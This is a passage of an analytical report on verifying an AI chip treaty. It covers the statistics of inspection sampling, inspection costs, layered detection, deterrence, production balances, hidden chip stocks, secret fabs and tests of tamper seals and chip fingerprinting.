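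If there were 10 million H100s, inspectors would need about 299,000 examinations a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM's, which 82 H100s could complete in a year. For a run about 50 times larger, they would need 6,000. Both results agree with the simpler formula because the fuller version mainly converts a quantity of computation into a number of chips. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed. At half speed, a state would need twice as many chips, so inspectors would need about half as many examinations.

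Shavit finds that a state barely reduces its chance of being caught by using fewer chips for longer. If it halves the number of chips, the run lasts twice as long and inspectors get twice as many chances to catch it. In his calculations, the probability of detection falls by less than 5% even when the run lasts 100 times longer. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because each chip keeps its fingerprints after the run is over.

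A diversion check, by contrast, detects only chips that are missing when it takes place. Suppose a state removes 10,000 H100s from a declared data center, runs them for just over two days, long enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and puts them back. Inspectors will discover this only if they ask for one of those chips while it is gone. If they spread 727,000 examinations evenly over the year, they have a 90% chance of catching it, the same as for 64 chips that are missing all year. The inspections must be unannounced, because with three days' notice the operator could return every chip before the inspectors arrived.

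Several companies or states could also contribute a few chips each to one run. An inspector examining a single owner would then see only a small part of the violation. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock, which requires many more examinations. He thinks this is realistic only for the largest runs.

### Visiting sites instead of drawing chips

All these formulas assume that each chip is drawn independently, which could send inspectors to a different place for every chip. Choosing some data centers and examining many chips at each would be cheaper, but it changes the chance of detection. Suppose the 20.2 million chips were spread evenly over 200 data centers, and 10,000 were missing from one of them. Inspectors who visited 20 data centers would have a 10% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they examined at each.

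An estimate that looks much lower comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a system of private auditors for US chip exports. Grunewald estimates that if auditors visit larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months.

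Six months at this rate is 420 inspections. If each covered one chip, auditors would check 0.04% of the million chips and would have almost no chance of noticing that a particular one was missing. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 950,000 chips. The estimate therefore makes sense only if inspections are visits to whole sites and account for an average of at least 2,260 chips each. If auditors choose sites at random and sometimes return to the same one, the average has to be about 7,100.

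The visit would also have to reveal the loss of one chip among thousands. Grunewald has auditors check that the number of servers is right and inspect a few closely. A count would expose missing servers, but not dummies in their place. If dummies had replaced 100 of a site's 7,100 chips and auditors tested 20, they would have about a 25% chance of choosing at least one dummy. The 95% is best read as the chance that auditors visit the right site.

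The 95% figure is also an average over all chips. Auditors who concentrate on large sites could reach 95% without ever visiting the small sites that hold the remaining 5%. In a stock of one million chips, that would leave 50,000 unchecked, and a smuggler who understood the system would take chips from those small sites. If the loss of a few dozen chips matters under the treaty, visits to small sites would be at least as important as visits to large ones.

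### Chips that nobody has listed

A diversion check can't find chips that were never on the register, however large the sample. In the formula, N is the number of chips on the register, and M is the number of those that are non-compliant. If a state leaves 200,000 chips off its first declaration and keeps all the others where they should be, M is zero. Inspectors could examine every chip on the register and find nothing wrong.

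Existing records would not provide a complete list. CNAS proposed a register because BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Three years later, Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show how many chips a customer has received, which may differ from how many it has now. Shavit accepts that old chips whose owners nobody can identify would prevent his system from detecting training runs below a certain size.

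Inspectors can find some unlisted chips with an undeclared-item inspection, in which they start with the building instead of the register. Baker proposes that while they count chips and search rooms, they also check whatever leaves an unsearched room or the data center, so that the operator can't remove extra servers. They would use chip-detecting equipment in the offices, storerooms and plant rooms, and leave cameras there between visits.

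The sampling formula also applies in the server rooms. Suppose a hall has 10,000 declared chips and 500 unregistered ones, and inspectors read the serial numbers of chips at random positions in the racks. Almost 5% of the chips are unregistered, so 48 readings give a 90% chance of finding at least one. The operator could respond by copying registered serial numbers onto the extra chips. Inspectors would then notice only if they read both an original and its copy, and the chance of that with 48 readings is about 1%. A full count would still detect the extra chips, because it would find 500 more than were declared.

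No formula gives the chance of finding a locked room behind a false wall. That chance depends on the building, the equipment and how long the inspectors are allowed to stay. There appears to be no published detection rate from a trial, either for this kind of search or for inspections for undeclared items in general, and Baker gives none. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as "high", but this is their judgement, and it applies to checking that listed chips are in place, not to finding undeclared ones.

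Such a trial could be run today, with one team hiding chips in working data centers and another searching for them. If the searchers succeeded in 29 out of 29 attempts, we could be 95% confident that their detection rate was at least 90% against hiding places of that kind. A few successful searches would show much less. Shavit recommended in 2023 that companies practice chip inspections with governments and nonprofits, partly to improve cost estimates.

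### What the inspections would cost

Baker estimates 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year for a stock of 2.5 billion chips, about 124 times today's. He uses this larger stock to show that inspections would remain affordable even after that much growth. For today's stock, the same formula gives the 464 and 4,650 examinations a year in the table.

He compares these figures with the work of the IAEA, which made about 2,900 inspection visits in both 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some had advanced AI chips, so a similar number of visits could cover each of those several times a year. The IAEA also checked 25,000 seals a year. Baker guesses it examined another 140,000 items, assuming it took inventories at 80% of 700 facilities and looked at 250 items in each. His upper figure for chips is about three and a half times this total.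 A world with 2.5 billion AI chips would also be at least as rich as today's, so he concludes the burden relative to the world economy would be less than ten times the IAEA's.

Inspections also interrupt work. Baker assumes that nuclear power plants lose two days a year to them, which costs about 0.002% of world output. For chips, he makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that every examination stops 100 chips for a day and that AI chips produce all of world output. Detecting 10,000 missing or altered chips would then cost 0.006% of world output.

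These comparisons depend heavily on the size of the violation. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must examine about 2.3/M of the chips, whatever the total stock. That is 0.023% for a violation of 10,000 chips and 14% for one of 16. Under Baker's assumptions, interruptions for the smaller violation would reduce world output by about 4%, compared with 0.006% for the larger one. The 4% estimate is too high, because inspectors could examine many chips during one stoppage. If they stopped each group of 100 chips once a year, the loss would be about 0.3%, still more than 40 times Baker's figure for 10,000 chips.

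The number of inspectors grows in the same way. Shavit assumes that one person can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. At that rate, 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021, could catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. Catching 16 chips among 20.2 million would take about 2,900 inspectors.

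CNAS estimates that its mail-in program would cost $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of this pays for staff and equipment that could handle 30,000 inspections. Each additional inspection costs only $200, mainly for shipping. At that price, 2.9 million inspections would cost $580 million, excluding extra offices and staff. Under the original plan, inspections would affect 0.05% of chips, while CNAS estimates that 5% of advanced chips fail each year anyway, so replacing the inspected chips would not be a problem for data centers. If inspectors called in 14%, data centers would have to replace almost three times as many chips for inspection as for repair.

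Grunewald estimates that private auditors would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit. For 20.2 million chips, that is about $50 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' value. It would also require about 17,000 visits a year, nearly six times as many as the IAEA makes. Finding enough trained people whom both governments trust would probably be harder than paying for the visits.

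### Combining layers

Inspectors don't have to rely on one method. If several layers could each expose a violation, it stays hidden only when all of them miss it. Suppose they detect it with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and that each works or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Five layers that each have a 50% chance of detection would together have a 97% chance. The main attraction of a layered system is that no single method has to be nearly perfect. If one layer reached the 90% that Baker claims for it and the other four had a 20% chance each, the five together would reach 96%.

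Without the strong layer, those four would have a combined detection chance of 59%. Three layers still work against chips left out of the first declaration. Their combined chance of detection would be 49% if each had a 20% chance, and 88% if each had a 50% chance.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and some of them rely on the same methods. When a secret fab supplies a secret data center, four of the five layers are satellites and sales records, each used at both sites. If whatever defeated each method at the fab also defeated it at the data center, there would be only three independent chances of detection. At 50% each, they would give a combined chance of 88% instead of 97%.

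Baker and colleagues call their six newer layers "largely independent", and they describe the effectiveness of the three that depend on people as unclear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those accomplices can lie. A state that gave the work to a small group of trusted officers could weaken both layers at once.

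A single cause could also defeat every layer. For example, a spy inside the inspectorate might tell the state which chips inspectors had selected to check, which buildings they suspected, and who their informants were. Suppose there is a 20% chance of something like this, and that otherwise each of the five layers has an independent 50% chance of detecting the undeclared chips. The overall chance of detection is then 0.8 × 97%, or about 78%.

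Using ten layers instead of five would raise the chance of detection only from 78% to 80%, and no number of layers could raise it above that. Halving the chance of the shared failure to 10% would raise it to 87% with just five layers. Once inspectors have several reasonable layers, they should spend more on protecting the inspectorate from spies, and on using equipment and information from different sources, than on adding a sixth or seventh layer. The 20% chance of shared failure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often the layers of a chip treaty would fail together, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the system exists.

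Layers can also help each other. A tip from an employee may tell satellite analysts where to look, and a suspicious image may give inspectors grounds for a visit. Multiplying separate probabilities leaves this out, so the formula can also underestimate a system whose layers share information well. But sharing creates a risk, since a spy with access to the shared files could see everything.

### The weakest route

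A state that decides to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting diversion from data centers, 90% for secret fabs and 40% for chips missing from the first declaration, the chance of catching the state is 40%, not the 75% average. Improving the check on data centers from 95% to 99% would not change that. Inspectors should therefore keep moving effort towards whichever route is most attractive to the state.

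A state may prefer a route with a higher chance of detection if it is cheaper and faster. Building a secret fab takes years and costs far more than leaving a warehouse off a list. A state also has to guess the chance of detection on each route, and inspectors can make this difficult. Shavit suggests that they keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a state has to commit to a route before it knows what they will look for.

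Splitting a violation between routes does little to help a state avoid detection by random sampling, where the risk depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose each of six routes has a check with a 90% chance of detecting 5,000 missing chips. A state that took only a sixth of that number by one route would have about a 32% chance of being caught there, but if it did the same on all six, its overall chance of being caught would again be 90%. Splitting could work better against satellites. A satellite might pick out a building with 5,000 chips but be unable to distinguish one with 830 from an ordinary office, so dividing the chips among small buildings could defeat it completely.

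### When detection deters

Governments want verification to discourage violations as well as reveal them. A state that weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the state would lose if it were caught, and G is what it expects to gain from the violation. If the gain is worth 10 units and the chance of detection is 97%, the loss has to exceed 10.3. At 78% it has to exceed 12.8, and at 20% it has to exceed 50. The difference between 97% and 78% thus matters less for deterrence than whether other states would impose a serious penalty. If they would do nothing, even certain detection deters nobody.

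This version assumes that the state keeps its gain after being caught, as it would if it had already trained and copied the model. If inspectors find the hidden chips in time to stop the training run, the state gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition for deterrence becomes p × L > (1 − p) × G. With a 78% chance of detection, a loss of about 2.8 units is then enough to deter a gain of 10, which is a much smaller punishment than would be needed if the state kept its gain.

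The p in these conditions is the chance that other states detect the violation, believe the evidence and respond. If five layers together detect a violation 97% of the time but governments act on only half of those findings, p is about 48%. A missing chip that might be a clerical error, or an alteration that only one side's laboratory can detect, may never lead to a penalty. A state could also refuse an inspection it expected to fail. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but this works only if the treaty makes refusal a violation and other governments are willing to punish it.

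The conditions also do not guarantee restraint when the stakes are very high. A government that believed a secret model would give it lasting military superiority might value the gain G above any loss others could impose. It might also believe its rival was already cheating, and count avoiding the danger of falling behind as part of G. Better verification can reduce that fear by showing each side that the other is complying, even where no penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

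## Production records and the chips they cannot account for

A random sample from the register can show whether the listed chips are in place, but not whether the list is complete. To find that out, inspectors have to compare the list with an estimate of how many chips exist. They would draw up a balance, much as a shopkeeper does at the end of the year:

opening stock + production − destroyed chips − closing stock = difference to explain

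To work out how many chips a single country should have, inspectors would add production and imports to its starting stock, then subtract exports and destroyed chips. Suppose a country with no chip imports or exports starts the year with 2 million registered chips, makes 600,000 and destroys 90,000 under supervision. It should end the year with 2.51 million. If inspectors can account for only 2.495 million, the government has to explain the other 15,000. Inspectors can't tell from the balance alone how many of those are in transit, how many burned out and were thrown away without a record, and how many are in a secret data center.

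Careless disposal alone could leave a significant number of chips unaccounted for. If 5% of advanced chips fail each year, as CNAS estimates, this country would have about 100,000 dead chips to dispose of annually. If owners threw away one in ten of them without reporting it, 10,000 chips would be missing, which is the size of the smallest violation in Baker's cost estimate.

Production records show a gap only if the missing chips were recorded before they disappeared. If a fab makes 620,000 chips and reports 600,000, the extra 20,000 are missing from both the production figure and the closing stock, so the records still balance. Inspectors can catch this underreporting only with evidence of production that doesn't come from the fab's own reports.

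### Checking what a fab reports

A fab prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and tests them. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stage needs purchased materials or machines, so each gives inspectors another way to estimate how many chips were finished. The table lists the dominant firms as Koopmanschap and Barten described them in 2026.

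| What inspectors count | Dominant firms | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | TSMC, for almost all advanced processors | Many dies on each wafer don't work |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, whose CoWoS process has no rival of similar scale | A state could package dies at an undeclared plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory per chip varies, and a state may have a stockpile |
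| Chip-making machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Machines limit output but may stand idle |

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of the AI industry from public evidence, already makes a rough version of these checks. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it estimates how much wafer, packaging and memory capacity the leading chip designers use. Its *AI chip components documentation* suggests comparing these amounts with industry estimates of supply to test whether Epoch AI's chip sales figures are plausible.

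Wafers are easy to count, but the count shows only how many dies a fab attempted. Outsiders have to rely on the fab to report its yield, the share of those dies that work. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month with room for 60 large dies on each, or 600,000 dies in total. If it reports a yield of 50% when the true figure is 55%, it has 30,000 good dies a month that appear in no record, without buying any extra wafers. At this fab, each percentage point of yield equals 72,000 dies a year.

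Inspectors could ask to count the rejected dies and watch the fab crush them. But a rejected die isn't always useless, because designers often sell dies with a few faulty sections switched off. Inspectors would also have to test some of the rejects and agree with the fab on what counts as broken.

Hidden dies are useless for AI until someone packages them with memory, so records of memory sales can expose a fab that reports a falsely low yield. To estimate the number of chips from the amount of memory, inspectors need to know which models the fab makes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and its successor, the H200, has 141, so 10 million gigabytes would be enough for 125,000 H100s or about 71,000 H200s. Inspectors could identify the models by examining some finished chips, but this would not work for memory that a state had bought before the treaty and kept in a warehouse.

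Sales of chipmaking machines set an upper limit on chip output. That limit is probably close to actual output today, because CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes production as the binding constraint on new data centers and says that extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A treaty that restricted production would widen the gap by leaving machines idle, and the more idle machines a state had, the more hidden chips it could make without buying more machines.

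These checks are most useful when the records come from companies that answer to different governments. A fab in Taiwan that wanted to hide output would also have to obtain memory from South Korean or American firms without leaving a record. A state with its own fabs, packaging plants and memory makers could order all of them to falsify their records to match, and inspectors could no longer use one company's records to check another's. In-line instruments and portal monitoring would give inspectors independent figures.

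Another independent check estimates the number of chips from how they are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China has obtained by any route, while a companion article bases its estimate on the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. If the models needed far more chips than the records showed, inspectors would have a reason to look for unrecorded chips. The comparison can't reveal chips that have not yet been used for anything visible.

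### How measurement error hides chips

Suppose inspectors combine all their evidence and estimate that a country made 10 million chips last year, with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake in an estimate) of 100,000, or 1% of output. If the estimate is higher than the country declared, either the country has hidden chips or the estimate is too high. Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm.

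If they are willing to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they should ignore any gap smaller than 1.645 standard errors, or about 164,500 chips. When a state hides H chips and the standard error is σ, their chance of noticing is

Φ(H/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. They would notice 100,000 hidden chips about 26% of the time and 329,000 about 95% of the time. Hiding 10,000 chips would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%, so the balance would be almost worthless against a violation of that size.

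Inspectors can catch more violations by raising the alarm at a smaller gap, but they will then accuse more honest states:

| False alarms in honest years | Smallest gap that raises an alarm | Chance of noticing 100,000 hidden chips | Chance of noticing 329,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 233,000 | 9% | 83% |
| 5% | 164,500 | 26% | 95% |
| 20% | 84,000 | 56% | 99% |

If inspectors drew up a separate balance each year for 20 fabs, roughly the number that Scher and Thiergart think make cutting-edge AI chips, a 5% rate of false alarms would lead them to accuse an honest fab about once a year. Governments would soon stop taking the accusations seriously. Inspectors would do better to respond to a gap by recounting the stock and testing the rejects, and to accuse the state only if the gap remained. They could then use a fairly sensitive alarm, though it would mean more work.

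Inspectors can reduce missed violations and false alarms together only by measuring output more accurately. Averaging two estimates with independent errors, each with a standard error of 100,000 chips, would lower the standard error to about 71,000 and raise the chance of detecting 100,000 hidden chips from 26% to 41%. For a 95% chance of detecting 10,000, inspectors would need a standard error of about 3,000, or 0.03% of output. Estimates based on wafers and yields seem unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would need to count individual chips as they left the production line.

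Adding up several years of production balances makes hidden chips easier to detect only if the errors in those balances partly cancel. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips every year for four years. If each year's error is independent, inspectors have a 64% chance of noticing the total of 400,000. If they make the same mistake about the fab's yield every year, the error grows as fast as the hidden stock, and the chance stays at the single-year figure of 26%.

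### How accurate the public figures are

The hypothetical 1% error is much smaller than anything outsiders can achieve now. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 25%.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales mostly by dividing the company's revenue by estimated chip prices. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the results. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 7% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but only about 2% too low for the two combined. Epoch may have assigned some revenue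 to the wrong generation, which would hardly affect the total.

Other companies disclose less, and Epoch has had to make larger corrections to its estimates for them. After Amazon published a figure for its Trainium2 chip, Epoch AI (2026) reduced its estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. It also raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. A treaty that set its limits in H100-equivalents would need an accurate record of chip models as well as numbers.

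A bookkeeping mistake had a similar effect. Epoch AI assigns chips to large owners and puts the remainder in "Other". In April 2026, it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from that remainder, which made "Other" too large by about a million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total (Epoch AI, 2026). A treaty inspectorate that made the same mistake might have started searching for a million chips that did not exist.

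### Chips with no known owner

The estimate of 20.2 million chips in the world, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, comes from Epoch. They divide it as follows: 15.7 million traced to a named company, 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belonging to other owners. They call all of these chips, but Epoch's own totals of about 20 million are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts most chips at 8-bit precision rather than 16-bit, which usually makes little difference.)

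Most of the "other" chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, so the 4.5 million figure is not a count of missing chips. Epoch AI thinks the largest group of owners may be "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them. Other chips in the category belong to computing projects that governments outside the United States have championed. The carmaker Tesla said it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. Epoch has no complete breakdown of the category, but an inspectorate with legal powers could ask these companies what they own. The chips that Epoch attributes to China are listed without individual owners because Epoch hasn't divided them among Chinese companies, not because they are hidden.

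Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, however, because Epoch's totals start from company sales, so the 20.2 million would not include chips from a secret fab.

A chip with a known owner could also be hidden. Epoch records who owns chips, not where they are, and has identified data centers holding only about 15% of the total. A state could move chips from a well-known company's stock to a secret building, and they would still be counted among the 15.7 million.

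Ordinary delays produce gaps too. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming each chip enters use three months after its sale. The other 4 million would be in warehouses, in lorries or with server makers. If inspectors compared sales with running chips on a single day, this gap would look like a violation hundreds of times larger than Baker's 10,000 chips. They would have to track individual chips through those three months, and a state could blame the delay for chips that had really disappeared.

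These totals are out of date. According to summaries on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page from late 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has kept pace, it will be near 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same page.

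Epoch has also begun to use customs records, which show where chips go. By this method, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. The lower figure counts chips by owner rather than location, and it leaves out smuggled chips. But a treaty inspectorate that found one set of records giving twice the share of another would have to explain the difference before it could trust either.

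### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Accurate production counts are not enough if the fab doesn't know who its customer is. American export rules have barred TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million processors, or 100 times the low end of Baker's range.

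TSMC made the dies in a known fab, tested them, invoiced the customer and received payment. Nobody has suggested that it miscounted its wafers. An inspector who compared wafers, yield and shipments would have found that everything matched, because the false entry was the customer's name, which that comparison does not check.

Baker's treaty might have exposed the scheme at the next step, because inspectors could have checked for diversion at the buyer's premises if the dies were already on the register. A bare die without memory isn't yet a working AI chip. If states registered chips only after packaging, 2 million dies could leave a fab unregistered, and a packaging plant elsewhere could turn them into processors unknown to inspectors. The register should therefore begin with the wafer, and the treaty's monitoring should extend to packaging plants.

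Since January 2025, US export rules have required a fab to presume that an advanced die is meant for a restricted AI chip. The presumption is lifted if an approved designer or packaging company vouches for the die, or if the fab packages it and confirms that it has too few transistors for such a chip. This makes a front company less useful, because the fab no longer relies only on what its customer tells it.

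TechInsights could find the die because Huawei sells its processors, so outsiders could get one. They could not get a processor that a government kept in a secret data center. To catch the false customer, inspectors would have to start at the fab and check that each large buyer had a real use for the chips it ordered.

### Secret fabs

A state could avoid all these records by building a secret fab. The fab would need lithography machines to print the circuits, and hundreds of other machines to deposit, etch, clean and measure the layers. It would also need silicon wafers, specialised chemicals and gases, very pure water, a large and steady supply of electricity, and experienced engineers. The machines need spare parts and regular servicing, often by the company that sold them. A supplier could report that it had lost track of a machine, or that it kept receiving orders for parts from an address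 without a declared fab.

Making fewer chips wouldn't make a secret fab much smaller. At 18 good dies per wafer, 10,000 chips would take only about 560 wafers, which a large fab could process in a couple of days. But each wafer still has to go through every step, so the secret fab would need at least one machine of almost every kind. A state that wanted 10,000 chips would find it far easier to understate the yield of a declared fab. In the earlier example of a fab that attempts 7.2 million dies a year, it would have to understate the yield by only about 0.14 percentage points.

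EUV machines are the hardest item to obtain secretly, because ASML sells only a few dozen a year. But a fab can make AI chips without them. The Chinese company SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, which need more steps and yield fewer good dies. These machines are more common, and Chinese companies bought many of them before export controls tightened. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If China succeeds in making such machines, inspectors will no longer be able to use ASML's sales records to put an upper limit on the number of advanced fabs it could have.

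Some Chinese capacity has already gone unannounced. In 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building chip plants under the names of other companies. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. This is evidence that a large company can conceal who controls a fab, but not that anyone can conceal the fab itself, since the trade group knew about the plants within about a year of Huawei's move into chip production. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit the plants regardless of which company was named as the owner.

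The capacity of these plants is harder to estimate. Chinese companies can probably make processor dies faster than they can obtain memory for them, so memory supply may be a better indicator of how many AI chips are finished than the number of fabs. That could change as Chinese memory makers expand. Public data on Chinese computing clusters are also limited. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for these clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little information is available.

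Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs will become more feasible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls and simpler chips become good enough. They still expect such a fab to be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplies.

### Chips made before the treaty

Checks at fabs miss chips made before the treaty takes effect. Inspectors would have to work out how many existed at the start from years of records of sales, resales and disposals.

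If a state leaves 200,000 chips out of its first declaration, they are missing from both the opening and closing stock, so later balances don't reveal the omission. Inspectors have one good opportunity to detect it, when they compare the first declaration with companies' sales. If they could estimate a stock of 20 million chips with a standard error of 1%, and accepted a 5% false alarm rate, they would have a 26% chance of detecting the 200,000 missing chips. The omission would have to be about 660,000 chips for that chance to reach 95%.

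Much of the old stock should be fairly easy to list. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They have asset registers, and their suppliers have matching invoices. Outsiders have to estimate the stock from revenue and prices, and these records would remove most of the uncertainty in those estimates.

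Older chips with smaller owners are harder to account for, because an owner can say it threw them away. The cloud company CoreWeave reported owning 17,000 graphics chips at the end of 2022. Epoch couldn't establish which models they were, assumed that the company retired about half of them the next year, and left them all out of its estimate. They were mostly weak chips, and nobody suspects CoreWeave of hiding them. But a government that wanted to keep 17,000 better chips could claim it had thrown them away, and nobody could disprove the claim unless there had been an elimination inspection at the time.

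If inspectors control new production, a hidden stock of old chips can't grow, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only when a state joined. But the stock would shrink slowly. At CNAS's failure rate of 5% a year, a state that hid 100,000 chips at the start would still have about 77,000 working after five years. Delaying the treaty also makes the first declaration harder to check, because the stock of unregistered chips will multiply by about 2.5 each year if sales keep growing at their recent rate.

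## Tests of tamper detection, cameras and location checks

Once a chip is on the register, inspectors must make sure nobody moves or alters it between their visits. They can seal its cabinet, film the room, or have the chip send evidence of its location. Researchers can try to defeat these safeguards in a laboratory long before any treaty exists, so estimates of how well the safeguards work can rest partly on tests.

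### Seals

A seal leaves evidence that somebody has opened a container, but it doesn't delay an intruder as a lock does or call the guards as an alarm does. Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal may be easy to break, provided it is hard to repair. The simplest kind is a numbered metal strap that can only be opened by cutting it. An electronic fibre-optic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of cable and records an opening if a pulse fails to return. In a version without electronics, inspectors photograph the end of a bundle of fibres and compare it with a later photograph, which will look different if somebody has cut or replaced the bundle.

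Inspectors could seal a store of old chips and skip the recount as long as the seals stayed intact. Seals are less suitable for a working data center, where technicians have to open cabinets for repairs. CNAS estimates that 5% of advanced chips fail each year, but Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where only about 0.45% were replaced each year. In a hall with 10,000 chips, those rates would mean 500 or 45 replacements a year, each breaking a seal that inspectors would have to renew.

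The most thorough tests of seals come from a team that Roger Johnston led at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* covers 94 seals, some commercial and others developed by the US government, most of them in widespread use. The team learned how to defeat all 94, which means getting at what the seal protects without leaving evidence an inspector would notice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) counted 132 successful entries.

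In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the work to another 198 seals. They demonstrated 289 different attacks, at least one for every seal, and defeated each seal quickly using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor indicator of effectiveness, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

These results show that every seal had a weakness, but they don't show how often a working inspector would miss an attack. Two smaller trials tested how well people detect tampering. In one, at a conference on security seals, Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages had been opened. An undergraduate had done the tampering quickly with ordinary tools, and the experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is much cheaper than a nuclear seal, so this result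 may not apply to treaty inspectors.

In the other trial, volunteers compared genuine clay seal impressions with counterfeits. They were wrong almost a third of the time, often by calling genuine impressions fake. The counterfeits were 7.5 to 9.5% smaller on average, but this was easy to miss without an original beside them. Johnston notes that modern inspectors rarely have a genuine seal for comparison, a problem a treaty could easily fix.

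A state could practise on sample seals for months and would control the building, advantages that the Los Alamos team did not need. Seals designed in the past 20 years may be better than the ones in these studies. But Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, warns that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat, so inspectors shouldn't trust a new design until a hostile team has tried to defeat it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommended this kind of testing for nuclear safeguards. In the 2002 tests, simple changes to a seal or how it was used often made it much more effective, but users almost never adopted them.

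Inspectors should still open some sealed stores at random and count the chips inside. If they never did, a state that could defeat the seals would take its chips from those stores, where sampling could not catch it.

### Telling one chip from another

An inspector who opens a cabinet still has to confirm that the chip inside is the one on the register. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a quick screen, because a smuggler can copy one onto a dummy. To confirm the chip's identity, inspectors would switch it on and use a process called attestation. Modern AI chips each contain a unique secret key, and a chip that signs an unpredictable message with that key must either be the right chip or have a copy of its key.

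A state that owns a chip and has a laboratory may be able to copy the chip's key. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's security features are not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. They tested an alternative that needs no key and relies on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the parts succeed differs from chip to chip, so inspectors can use it as a fingerprint. A starting number, called a seed, changes the race, so an answer recorded for one seed can't be reused for another.

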